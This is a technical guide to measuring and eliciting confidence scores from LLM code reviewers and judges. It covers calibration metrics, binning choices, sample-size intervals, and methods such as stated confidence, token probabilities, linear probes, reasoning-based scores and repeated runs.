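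Suppose a reviewer says "real" or "not real", is right 80% of the time in both cases, and always states 80% confidence. Its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting which verdicts are right, because every score is the same. If the analyst converts each verdict into a probability that the finding is real, 80% after "real" and 20% after "not real", the AUROC for separating real findings from false ones is 0.8, but this mostly measures the verdicts themselves. The first AUROC is the one to use for testing whether confidence adds anything to the verdicts.

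### Error against the share accepted

Someone who uses confidence to decide which findings to act on can plot that decision directly. The analyst sorts the verdicts from the highest score to the lowest, accepts them in that order, and records the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. The 1,000 findings allow only four cut-offs that differ in effect:

| Lowest score accepted | Share accepted | Wrong among accepted | Precision | Recall |
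|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 40% | 55% | 45% | 60% |
| 85 | 70% | 64% | 36% | 85% |
| 70 | 90% | 68% | 32% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 70% | 30% | 100% |

Thresholds of 80 and 85 keep the same findings, with 36% precision and 85% recall. Nearly two in three of these findings are false, although their scores all imply at least an 85% chance of being real. No threshold brings the error rate below 55%. With a perfect ranking, the error rate would stay at zero until 30% of findings had been accepted.

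The curve of error against share accepted does not count the real findings that the cut-off discards, so the table includes recall. The curve, like precision, changes with the base rate, while AUROC does not.

Some studies summarise the curve by the area under it, usually after redrawing it as accuracy against the share of verdicts rejected. When a model gives few distinct scores, this area depends heavily on how the analyst joins the points. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had a model classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence scores, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of its verdicts gave 97.9% accuracy. Reaching 98% meant rejecting 39.7%, because there was no cut-off in between. A straight line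 between the two points would include cut-offs that the user can't choose, so the researchers recommend a stepped line.

Switching from straight lines to steps reversed the ranking of methods. One method used the share of four runs that agreed as its confidence, which can take very few values. Averaged over four datasets, that method ranked first of five with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683).

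By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the user rejects everything. A straight line to that point credits a scorer with accuracy it never reached, and the line is longer when the scorer uses fewer distinct scores. For the 1,000 findings, drawing the curve with steps gives an area of 0.38 for the example's scores and 0.30 for a scorer that gives every finding a 30. Straight lines give 0.51 and 0.65, which ranks the useless constant scores above the example's.

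### Groups, ties and round numbers

If a model uses only four scores, each score can be its own group, but if it uses many, the analyst has to sort them into ranges. The calibration error then depends on the ranges. Suppose 100 findings have a score of 62 and 72 of them are real, while 100 others have a score of 68 and 58 of them are real. In a single group from 60 to 70, the mean confidence and the share of findings that are real are both 65%, so the error is zero. If the analyst splits the findings into two groups at 65, the error is 10 percentage points in each group.

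The effect on real data can be large. Dai and Wang calculated ECE in three ways from the same GPT-5.2 answers and scores on a standard set of multiple-choice questions. The result was 0.082 with ten ranges of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten groups of equal size.

Round numbers make this worse because they tend to fall on the borders between ranges. With ten equal ranges, a score of 90 may be grouped with the 80s or the 90s depending on how the program handles borders, and that one score may account for a third of the data. Groups of equal size can also split verdicts with the same score between two groups. If there are only a dozen or so distinct scores, it is simplest to give each its own group and merge only those with very few verdicts.

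These choices usually affect a system's ECE more than they affect how it compares with other systems. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested five grouping rules on the scores of a model called Laya. The ECE of the original scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, but two corrected versions had a lower ECE under every rule, and the order of the three versions never changed. An ECE of 0.10 from one study and 0.12 from another therefore don't show which system is better calibrated if the studies used different grouping rules.

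Some measures also depend on how confidence scores are converted to probabilities. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked for confidence from 1 to 10 and converted it by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, so a score of 5 became 44%. Dividing the raw score by 10 would have made it 50%. Switching between these formulas changes the ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC.

### How many verdicts are enough

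All of these figures are estimates from a sample. If 90 of 100 verdicts in a group were right, the true rate could easily be lower or higher than 90%. A standard 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of verdicts and z is 1.96. For 90 right out of 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%. So 100 verdicts can't distinguish a system that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 93% of the time. With 9 right out of 10, the interval is 60% to 98%, and with 900 out of 1,000 it is 88% to 92%.

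In the example, the interval is 40% to 50% for findings scored 95 and 20% to 30% for those scored 85, so the difference between these two groups is reliable. The intervals for scores of 70 (13% to 23%) and 50 (6% to 17%) overlap, so it would be unwise to base a policy on the difference between them. The AUROC of 0.67 has an interval of about 0.63 to 0.70. With only 100 findings in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.56 to 0.77.

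Chance also inflates ECE in small samples. The share of correct verdicts in a group will almost never exactly equal the group's average confidence, and because ECE ignores the sign of each difference, these chance differences add up instead of canceling out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that the usual estimate is too high even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose 100 verdicts each have an 80% chance of being right, the scorer gives each a confidence of 80% or very close to it, and the analyst divides them into ten groups of ten. The ECE will be about 0.10 on average, although the true value is zero. With 1,000 verdicts in ten groups it will be about 0.03, and with 10,000 about 0.01.

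*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes estimating how much of the measured calibration error is due to chance and subtracting it. The paper also warns that this excess can differ between models, so comparing two models on the same small sample doesn't fully solve the problem. Using fewer groups reduces the excess but lets more overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within each group. The Brier score needs no groups and doesn't have this bias, but its reliability and resolution components do, because chance differences between groups increase both.

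The intervals above also assume that the verdicts are independent. Findings from the same pull request often aren't, because one misunderstanding of the code can produce several false findings. Suppose 1,000 findings come from 50 pull requests, 20 from each, and the labels of any two findings from the same request have a correlation of 0.2. The 1,000 findings then estimate the share that are real only as precisely as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 208, independent findings would, so the intervals should be more than twice as wide.

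Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. They drew students at random with replacement, kept each student's answers together, and recalculated every measure. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The interval for ECE was typically about 0.02 wide, on datasets of 3,559 to 10,804 answers. The same method would resample pull requests for a code reviewer and papers for a paper reviewer.

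### Different kinds of finding

A scorer can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on each type of case. Matta and colleagues stress that calibration holds only for the mix of cases on which it was measured. Suppose 500 findings are about style and 10% of them are real, while another 500 are about crashes and 50% of them are real. A scorer that gives every finding 30% confidence has an ECE of zero overall, but it is 20 points too high on style and 20 points too low on crashes. If next month's findings are mostly about style, the same scorer will be overconfident overall.

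How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy can also depend on the test set. After the training run that Wang and colleagues describe, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Confidence scores that were about right on the easier set would be much too high on the hard one.

AUROC can mislead in the same way. Suppose there are 500 reported typos, of which 90% are real, and 500 criticisms of a program's design, of which 30% are real. If a scorer gives every typo a 90 and every design criticism a 60, its AUROC over all 1,000 is 0.81, which looks good. Within each kind, it is 0.5, no better than chance. The scores only separate typos from design criticisms, which the programmer could already do. Calibration and AUROC should therefore be calculated separately for each kind of finding that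 is common enough to support it.

Verdicts without a usable score can also distort the results. A model may refuse to answer, or it may write something that a program can't read as a number. *Confidence Bench* gave such responses a random answer and a confidence of 25%, because leaving them out would have inflated the results of the models that refused most often on hard questions. A reviewer's findings have no such default, so it is best to report how many there were and how many were right.

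### The minimum to report

No single measure covers calibration, discrimination and the effect of a cut-off, but a short list does. For the 1,000 findings it would look like this, with 95% intervals that assume the findings are independent:

| What to report | Value in the example | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of verdicts and share right | 1,000 and 30% | 27% to 33% |
| Mean confidence minus share right | 52.5 points | 50 to 55 |
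| ECE, with the grouping rule | 0.525, one group per score | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| Brier score | 0.472 | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Brier score of always stating the share right | 0.210 | |
| AUROC, with ties counted as half | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Precision at the threshold in use, here 80 | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Recall at that threshold, among findings raised | 85% | 81% to 89% |

A report of these figures should include the table listing each score, the number of verdicts with that score, and the share of them that were right, so that readers can recalculate the figures. It should also give the source of the labels, an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and the number of verdicts that had no score. If there is room for only two numbers, they should be the Brier score, shown next to its constant baseline, and AUROC. The Brier comparison shows whether the confidence is worth using as it is, and AUROC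 shows whether it would be worth correcting.

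## Getting a confidence score from one reviewer

A confidence score can come from four sources in a single run of a reviewer: the number the model writes when asked, the probabilities of the tokens it produces, its internal activations, and the reasoning it writes before the verdict. Asking for a number works with any model, but the other sources need access that many companies don't offer, or a supply of verdicts with known labels.

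### Asking for a number

One extra instruction in the prompt is enough to get a model to state its confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models a quiz of 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 100 meant certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. The team wrote the questions and kept them private, so no model could have memorised the answers. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or a mental picture of moving objects, and others asked for one particular word in a well-known book. A quarter had answers the models could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

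Each model took the quiz three times. The table gives averages for five of the models, along with the Brier score each would have received by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Correct | Brier score | Brier score of the constant forecast | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
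| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. Opus 4.6 gave more wrong answers but matched Gemini's Brier score, and it improved on the constant forecast by 43%, compared with 28% for Gemini.

Flash-Lite would have done much better by stating 55% every time. Nearly all its scores were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100, and the high ones were often wrong. It also did worse than Google's older Gemini 2.5 models, so a newer model doesn't necessarily state its confidence more accurately. The larger model from each generation had the lower Brier score, so size was a more reliable guide than newness.

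The prompt may also influence the confidence scores. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25%, the value the prompt gave for guessing, although they were right more often than that.

Another design has the model give a probability for each possible answer, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. In tests on a broad set of multiple-choice questions, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that this gave better scores than asking for a single number and used relatively few tokens. A code reviewer could divide its confidence among "real", "not real" and "can't tell from this code".

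### Hard questions and easy ones

A model's overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis plan and gave 11 models six sets of questions. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and solved only 36% of them, while OpenAI's o3 stated 76% on school reading questions and got 98% right.

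These tests differ in more than difficulty, so the team built a set called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. A typical question gives the sex of an American who has lived to at least 25 and asks at what age that person will die. The model must also state the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the labels don't depend on human judgement.

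With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. So the actual probability rose by 82 points, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard–easy effect. Part of the explanation is statistical. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and varies too little with difficulty, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Overconfidence measured on a benchmark therefore partly reflects the benchmark's difficulty. In code review, a verdict with a confidence score of 80 could be much less likely to be right about a subtle timing bug than about a misspelt variable name.

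Some models had probably memorised the life tables. A model that checked the written reasoning found strong evidence of this in 22% of answers, and in over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard–easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the answers with no such evidence.

### Judging someone else's work

Reviewing existing work is a different task from answering a quiz. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The model picks one and states its confidence from 0 to 100.

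A judge that always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so the error rate is a useful comparison. The table also includes the ECE of the judges' token probabilities, which come from a separate run.

| Judge | Error rate | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 26% | 0.16 | not available |
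| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 0.18 | not available |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Nemo | 80% | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Most of the judges were overconfident, and some were little better calibrated than a judge that always reports 100% confidence. GPT-4o often gave a confidence of 90% or more but picked the right answer only half the time. Mistral Nemo was right on 20% of pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance. Something about the pairs or the scoring must have lowered its accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.74 is unlikely to carry over to other tasks.

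Models also give higher confidence scores than people do when reviewing papers. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 conference papers whose human reviews were public. Most models' confidence scores were 0.3 to 0.8 points above the human average, on a scale that runs from 1 to 5 for the human reviewers. For two Qwen models, the gap exceeded one point at some conferences. Nobody knows which of these reviews were right, so the extra confidence could in principle be justified.

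### A model's own answers

If a reviewer scores its own findings, the scores are likely to be higher still. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a multiple-choice question with one of its four answers, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: asking for a percentage, asking for one of seven levels from "very low" to "very high", and asking whether the answer was true and reading off the probability of the token "true".

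| How the researchers measured confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answers, average of six open models | The same for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Seven worded levels | 27 points | 22 points |
| Probability of "true" | 16 points | 8 points |

The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had the largest gap of any model, at 46 points on the worded scale. Smaller gaps also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options.

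The researchers presented each of the four options, including the three wrong ones, as the model's reply instead of letting the model choose, so the extra confidence came from the answer's place in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model is more confident in an answer it seems to have written, as though it must have had a reason for giving it. Wording could explain part of the gap, since one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

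Michael and colleagues found large differences between models in a similar test. They told models to treat answers as their own and rate their confidence in them, although about half of the answers were deliberate falsehoods. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, while o3's was 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were right.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose putting the answer in a user message before asking for confidence. In their main test, this lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how they measured confidence. The code-review plugin already does something similar by having a fresh instance score each finding. But putting the answer in a user message doesn't remove overconfidence. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was 198% to 315% when the answers were presented as the model's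 own, and still 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's.

### Why models claim too much

The best-supported explanation is instruction tuning, which turns a *base model* that has learned only to continue text into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good replies and on judgements of which replies people prefer.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after this training, using the probabilities each model gave to the four options. Tuning raised accuracy by about 4 points but also raised ECE by 0.13 on average. Putting the question in chat format, with marked turns for user and assistant, added another 0.03. Together, the two changes raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, but only from 0.06 to 0.11 for the larger Llama 3.1 model.

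The comparison doesn't show which part of the training is responsible, but earlier work suggests two possible causes. Reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, may score confident replies higher whether or not they are right. Training on preferences may also push nearly all the probability onto one favoured answer, even when a rejected answer might be correct.

Instruction tuning can't fully explain high stated confidence, because the confidence that base models state is also poorly calibrated. When the researchers asked for a separate percentage for each option, ECE averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format. So a base model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still state poorly calibrated percentages.

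Another proposed cause is that models copy how people write about confidence. On LifeEval, 91% of the scores from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as people's estimates tend to be, but fewer than 1% of token probabilities were. This is good evidence that models copy people's rounding, but weaker evidence that they copy people's overconfidence. Whatever the cause, high scores are common. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), five models worked through 10,000 reasoning problems, and most of their confidence scores exceeded 90% despite large differences in accuracy.

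### Reasoning before the score

Models that reason at length before answering usually give more accurate confidence scores. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same base models. The reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, for example, GLM-Z1 and the non-reasoning GLM-4 were almost equally accurate (82% and 81%), but GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE (0.029 versus 0.084) and a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.68).

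To find out which part of the reasoning helps, the team removed parts of one model's written reasoning and asked for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on the trivia questions:

| What the researchers removed | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| Alternatives, corrections and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.73 |
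| All reasoning | 0.150 | 0.69 |

Considering alternatives mattered most for calibration, and thinking explicitly about confidence mattered little. With the hedges removed, the model almost always stated a confidence of 95% or 65%. This was overconfident, but it ranked the answers better, because the 95% answers were generally right and the 65% answers were generally wrong.

Ordinary models benefited too. With three examples of slow reasoning in the prompt, GLM-4's ECE on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80. Adding "Wait" at the end of a reasoning model's reasoning to make it continue did not reliably help. A reviewer's prompt should therefore ask for specific ways the finding could be wrong, such as a check elsewhere in the code that prevents the bug, before asking for a score.

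In LifeEval, stated confidence also tracked the actual probability more closely for reasoning models (correlation 0.94) than for chat models (0.48), although memorised life tables may account for part of the difference. On the quiz by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort (0.121).

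But reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The model whose reasoning Yoon and colleagues edited rarely stated a confidence below 55%, which is a serious limitation when most candidate findings are false. On hard graduate-level questions outside mathematics, the six reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary models, but their confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.59).

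### The probability of the verdict token

The probability that a model gives to its verdict token can also serve as a confidence score. For a judge that must write A or B,

p(A) = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the model's raw scores for the two tokens, called *logits*. The confidence is p(A) if the judge picks A and 1 − p(A) if it picks B. A lead of 2 in the logits gives 88% confidence, and a lead of 7 gives 99.9%.

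The calculation costs nothing extra, but it needs an interface that returns the probabilities. According to Qi and colleagues, in March 2026 Anthropic's interface returned none for any Claude model. OpenAI's did not return them for reasoning models while reasoning was on, and returned them for GPT-5.4 only when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

Token probabilities are also a less reliable measure of confidence when the model reasons before it answers. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare them with stated confidence, but realised that the reasoning often states the answer first. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the next answer token is almost certain to be C whether or not C is right, so its probability measures how predictable the text is.

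The resulting score hardly varies. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check claims and return its verdict in a fixed data format, at least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. These probabilities had an AUROC of 0.37 for judging whether news summaries matched the articles, 0.52 for general facts and 0.51 for scientific claims. Likewise, in the JudgeBench results, the token probabilities of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same ECE as a constant confidence of 100%.

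For three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, confidence predicted correctness worse than guessing would, with AUROCs from 0.32 to 0.49 on the summaries and general facts. Wrong verdicts therefore tended to get higher confidence than right ones. This can happen if a model gives its highest confidence when it approves a summary and makes most of its mistakes by approving bad ones.

Scores with an AUROC well below 0.5 are still informative, because reversing their order turns an AUROC of 0.32 into 0.68. For the largest Qwen model on news summaries, the reversed scores would beat Qi and colleagues' alternative method, which reached 0.64. But knowing whether to reverse the scores requires labels, and the direction may differ on other material. On general facts, the same model's AUROC was 0.48, so reversing the scores would give only 0.52.

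Token probabilities can work well on other tasks. When GPT-4.1-mini checked AI-written text about job seekers at Indeed, a job site, its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.84 for whether the text used relevant skills, compared with 0.61 for its stated confidence. For whether the text made any factual claims about the person, the figures were 0.91 and 0.85. Stated confidence did better on exaggerated promises, with 0.74 compared with 0.60 for token probabilities.

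Published comparisons also disagree about which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies in which stated confidence, token probability or agreement between repeated answers performed best, and shows that the best method can change with how the methods are measured, even for identical answers. A ranking from another task is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method.

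### Weighting the digits

Stated confidence and token probabilities can be combined. A model that writes 95 may also have given substantial probability to 80, and the written number discards that information. The remedy is to average all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Wang and colleagues apply this to a score with one decimal place:

confidence = sum over digits d from 0 to 9 of P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

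Adding 0.05 moves each value to the middle of its range, so a 9 counts as 0.95. If the probabilities are 60% for 9, 25% for 8 and 15% for 5, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.55 = 0.865. A verdict with 90% on 9 and 10% on 8 would get 0.94, although the model would most likely write 0.9 for both.

Two-digit scores are harder to average if the model writes each digit as a separate token, because the interface gives the second digit's probabilities only for the first digit the model wrote. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore approximate the average by treating the digits as independent. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 95 or 80, and writes 95. The first digit averages 8.5 and the second looks certain to be 5, so the method gives 90 instead of the correct 87.5. The error is usually small because the first digit contributes most of the score. If every whole number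 is a single token, as *ConfTuner* assumes, the average is exact.

In classification tests, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that weighting raised AUROC by 0.009 over the plain stated number and by 0.047 over token probability. The gain in ranking is slight, but the scores no longer bunch on a few values, so users have many more thresholds to choose from. The method requires access to the token probabilities but no extra model calls.

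### Reading the model's activations

Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's activations contain information about confidence that its token probabilities lack. A *linear probe* tries to extract this information by multiplying each activation at one point in the model by a fixed weight and adding up the results to get a score. The weights are learned from verdicts with known labels, and the model does not change.

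In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained such probes for eight judge models, using about 23,000 pairs of answers in total. They recorded the activations at the last token for each verdict and fitted the probe's weights to minimize the Brier score. Layers near the middle of the model worked best. They also had the judge express its uncertainty in words before giving its verdict, so that the activations could reflect that uncertainty.

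The probes greatly improved calibration on material similar to their training data. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, ECE on questions with objectively correct answers was 0.131 for stated confidence and 0.025 for the probe. On JudgeBench, which was not used in training, the figures were 0.145 and 0.077. The probe needed one run of the judge, compared with ten for the methods based on repeated runs.

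The probe improved the ranking of verdicts much less. On JudgeBench, the same judge's AUROC was 0.58 for both stated confidence and the probe. The highest probe AUROC was 0.71, for a Qwen judge whose stated confidence already had 0.69. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, stated confidence was slightly better than the probe (0.64 and 0.62). Most of the probe's benefit on JudgeBench therefore came from lowering inflated confidence scores, which a simple correction fitted to labels might also do.

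On RewardBench, an easier set, the probes often did worse than stated confidence. For one small judge, ECE was 0.007 for stated confidence and 0.190 for the probe. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probes give cautious scores, which are too low when a judge is nearly always right, while stated confidence, which is usually too high, happens to be accurate there. A cautious score may be preferable where a false alarm would do serious harm, but it still needs checking on each new kind of material.

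A probe needs access to the activations, so outside users can build one only for models with public weights. It also needs labelled verdicts, and it may need to be refitted if the judge is trained further.

### Scoring the written checks

VERDI, the method that Qi and colleagues developed at Indeed, looks for conflicts between a verdict and the reasoning that led to it. The judge first splits the material into separate claims, then checks each claim against a source document, and only then gives its verdict. A program calculates three signals from this text:

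- Step–verdict alignment is the share of reasoning steps with a conclusion that supports the final verdict.
- Claim-level margin is the share of claims that fall on the majority side, so it is 1 if all claims pass or all fail.
- Evidence grounding is the share of quoted text that really appears in the source, with longer quotations counting for more.

The program also counts the words, hedges, negations and quotations. A formula called logistic regression turns these seven numbers into a probability, using weights fitted to labelled verdicts. The score needs no further calls to the judge and no token probabilities.

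In the paper's example, a text claims that a job seeker has five years of Python experience, led a team of 12 and holds a cloud-computing certificate. The CV supports the experience and the certificate but not the team, so the judge rules the text inaccurate. The margin is two-thirds. The paper also gives two-thirds for alignment, but by its own definition alignment should be one-third, because only the claim about the team supports a negative verdict.

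The example also shows a weakness in the signals, since low alignment doesn't always mean bad reasoning. One invented claim is enough to make the text inaccurate, so the verdict is sound even though most of the steps support the opposite verdict. This weakness is one reason to fit the weights to labels from the same task.

VERDI's AUROC with GPT-4.1-mini was 0.72 on news summaries, 0.74 on general facts and 0.91 on scientific claims. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, which gives no token probabilities while it reasons, the figures were 0.76, 0.66 and 0.80. For the Qwen3.5 models, VERDI scored 0.56 to 0.70, compared with 0.32 to 0.49 for the token probabilities. This comparison somewhat favours VERDI because it was trained on labels, unlike the token probabilities.

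VERDI can be compared directly with stated confidence on four of Indeed's own tasks. It did better at checking the accuracy of claims about a job seeker (0.83 against 0.63) and the relevance of skills (0.88 against 0.61). It did worse at checking whether the text made any such claims (0.81 against 0.85), and much worse at spotting exaggerated promises (0.46 against 0.74). That last task involves little checking against a source, so the reasoning gives VERDI less to measure.

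On pooled data from Indeed, the four simple word counts alone had an AUROC of 0.84, and adding the three signals didn't improve it (0.83). On general facts, adding the signals raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75. Weights fitted to Indeed's data were barely better than chance on news summaries, with an AUROC of 0.52, so another team will probably need to fit its own.

VERDI can't detect a judge that misreads the evidence and then reasons consistently from the mistake. In 59% of the errors on general facts, at least 80% of the judge's steps agreed with the wrong verdict. A code reviewer that misunderstands what a function returns could produce a consistent argument for a bug that doesn't exist. The method still reduces the work of human checkers. On three of Indeed's tasks, sending the least certain 18% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts to a person would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors.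 Those figures use the best cut-off for each task, so a cut-off chosen in advance would probably catch fewer.

### Choosing by access

Access rules out some methods before their quality matters. The table assumes that the reviewer already writes out its reasoning.

| What the user has | Method to try | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Stated confidence from a fresh instance that sees the finding as someone else's | One more short call | High scores on hard cases, and few distinct values |
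| Text output and several hundred labelled verdicts | VERDI-style score from the written checks | A prompt that separates the checks, and a fitted formula | Misses errors that are consistent with the reasoning |
| Token probabilities | Stated number weighted by digit probabilities | No extra calls | Little gain in ranking over the plain number |
| Model weights and thousands of labelled verdicts | Linear probe | Stored activations, and fitting again when the model changes | Scores too low on easier material |

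The verdict token's probability is easy enough to record wherever the interface provides it, but it is a poor first choice for a confidence score when the reviewer writes out its reasoning before the verdict. A user who can pay for the extra calls can also run the same reviewer several times.

Stated confidence is the baseline because everyone can get it, and a more elaborate score should have to beat it on the same labelled verdicts. A small improvement in AUROC may be chance, and calculating AUROC for both scores on the same resampled findings tests the difference more fairly. If the new score has a lower ECE but no better AUROC, correcting the stated confidence with the same labels is probably simpler.

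## Running the same reviewer several times

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a reviewer that calls a bug real in one run may call it false in the next. Repeating the review shows how often the verdict changes. The share of runs that give the most common verdict is the model's *self-consistency*, and many systems use it as a confidence score. Computing it requires no labels, token probabilities or activations. But running the review several times takes several times as much compute, and a model can repeat a wrong verdict as consistently as a correct one.

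### From votes to a score

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) traces this method to a 2022 paper by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, who used it to get better answers. They sampled several lines of reasoning for each problem and kept the most common answer. The idea was that a hard problem has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers. If so, agreement is a sign of correctness, and the share of runs that give the most common answer can serve as the confidence. If eight out of ten runs give 42, the confidence is 80%.

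This reasoning is weaker for a yes-or-no verdict, because all the wrong runs give the same answer. The majority's share also can't fall below 50%, and with five runs it can only be 60%, 80% or 100%.

Free-text answers need sorting by meaning before anyone can count them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use a rule that Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, which treats two answers as the same if each implies the other. "The function crashes on an empty list" and "an empty list crashes the function" belong together. "The function can crash" follows from both but implies neither, so it goes in another group. A measure called *semantic entropy* then summarises how spread out the answers are:

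semantic entropy = − sum over groups of (share of answers × natural logarithm of that share)

It is zero if all the answers are in one group. For ten answers split into groups of seven, two and one, it is 0.80.

### Matching findings across runs

For a reviewer that lists findings, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the reviewer several times on the same material, each time in a fresh session.
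2. Match the findings from different runs that describe the same problem.
3. Count how many runs reported each problem.

The second step is the hardest, because two runs rarely describe a bug in the same words. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a two-pass method to match findings to a list of known problems, and the same method would also match findings from different runs. A program first compares the file, the line numbers (allowing a difference of five lines) and the type of problem. This settles about 70% of cases, and a model judges the unclear ones.

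Two findings need more than a shared location to count as the same problem. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) scores each match on line numbers, shared keywords and error type. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) warns that its own scoring rule accepts a match on location alone, so a finding can get credit without identifying the error. Such loose matching makes runs seem to agree more than they do, while strict matching splits one problem into several that each seem rare.

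A run may leave out a problem because the reviewer never considered that part of the code, so an omission isn't necessarily a vote against the finding. A cleaner method is to pool the findings from all runs and then ask the reviewer several times whether each one is "real" or "not real", so that each repetition produces a vote on every finding.

### What five votes are worth

Suppose each run affirms a real finding with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.5. All five runs then affirm a real finding with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and a false one with probability 0.5⁵, or 0.031. Unanimity is about 19 times likelier for a real finding. For the invented set of 1,000 findings, 300 of them real, the votes would come out roughly like this:

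| Runs that affirm the finding | Real findings | False findings | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 177 | 22 | 89% |
| 4 | 98 | 109 | 47% |
| 3 | 22 | 219 | 9% |
| 2 | 2 | 219 | 1% |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 131 | 0% |

Vote counts rank the findings well, but a finding's share of the votes is not its probability of being real. Fewer than half of the findings with four votes out of five (80%) are real.

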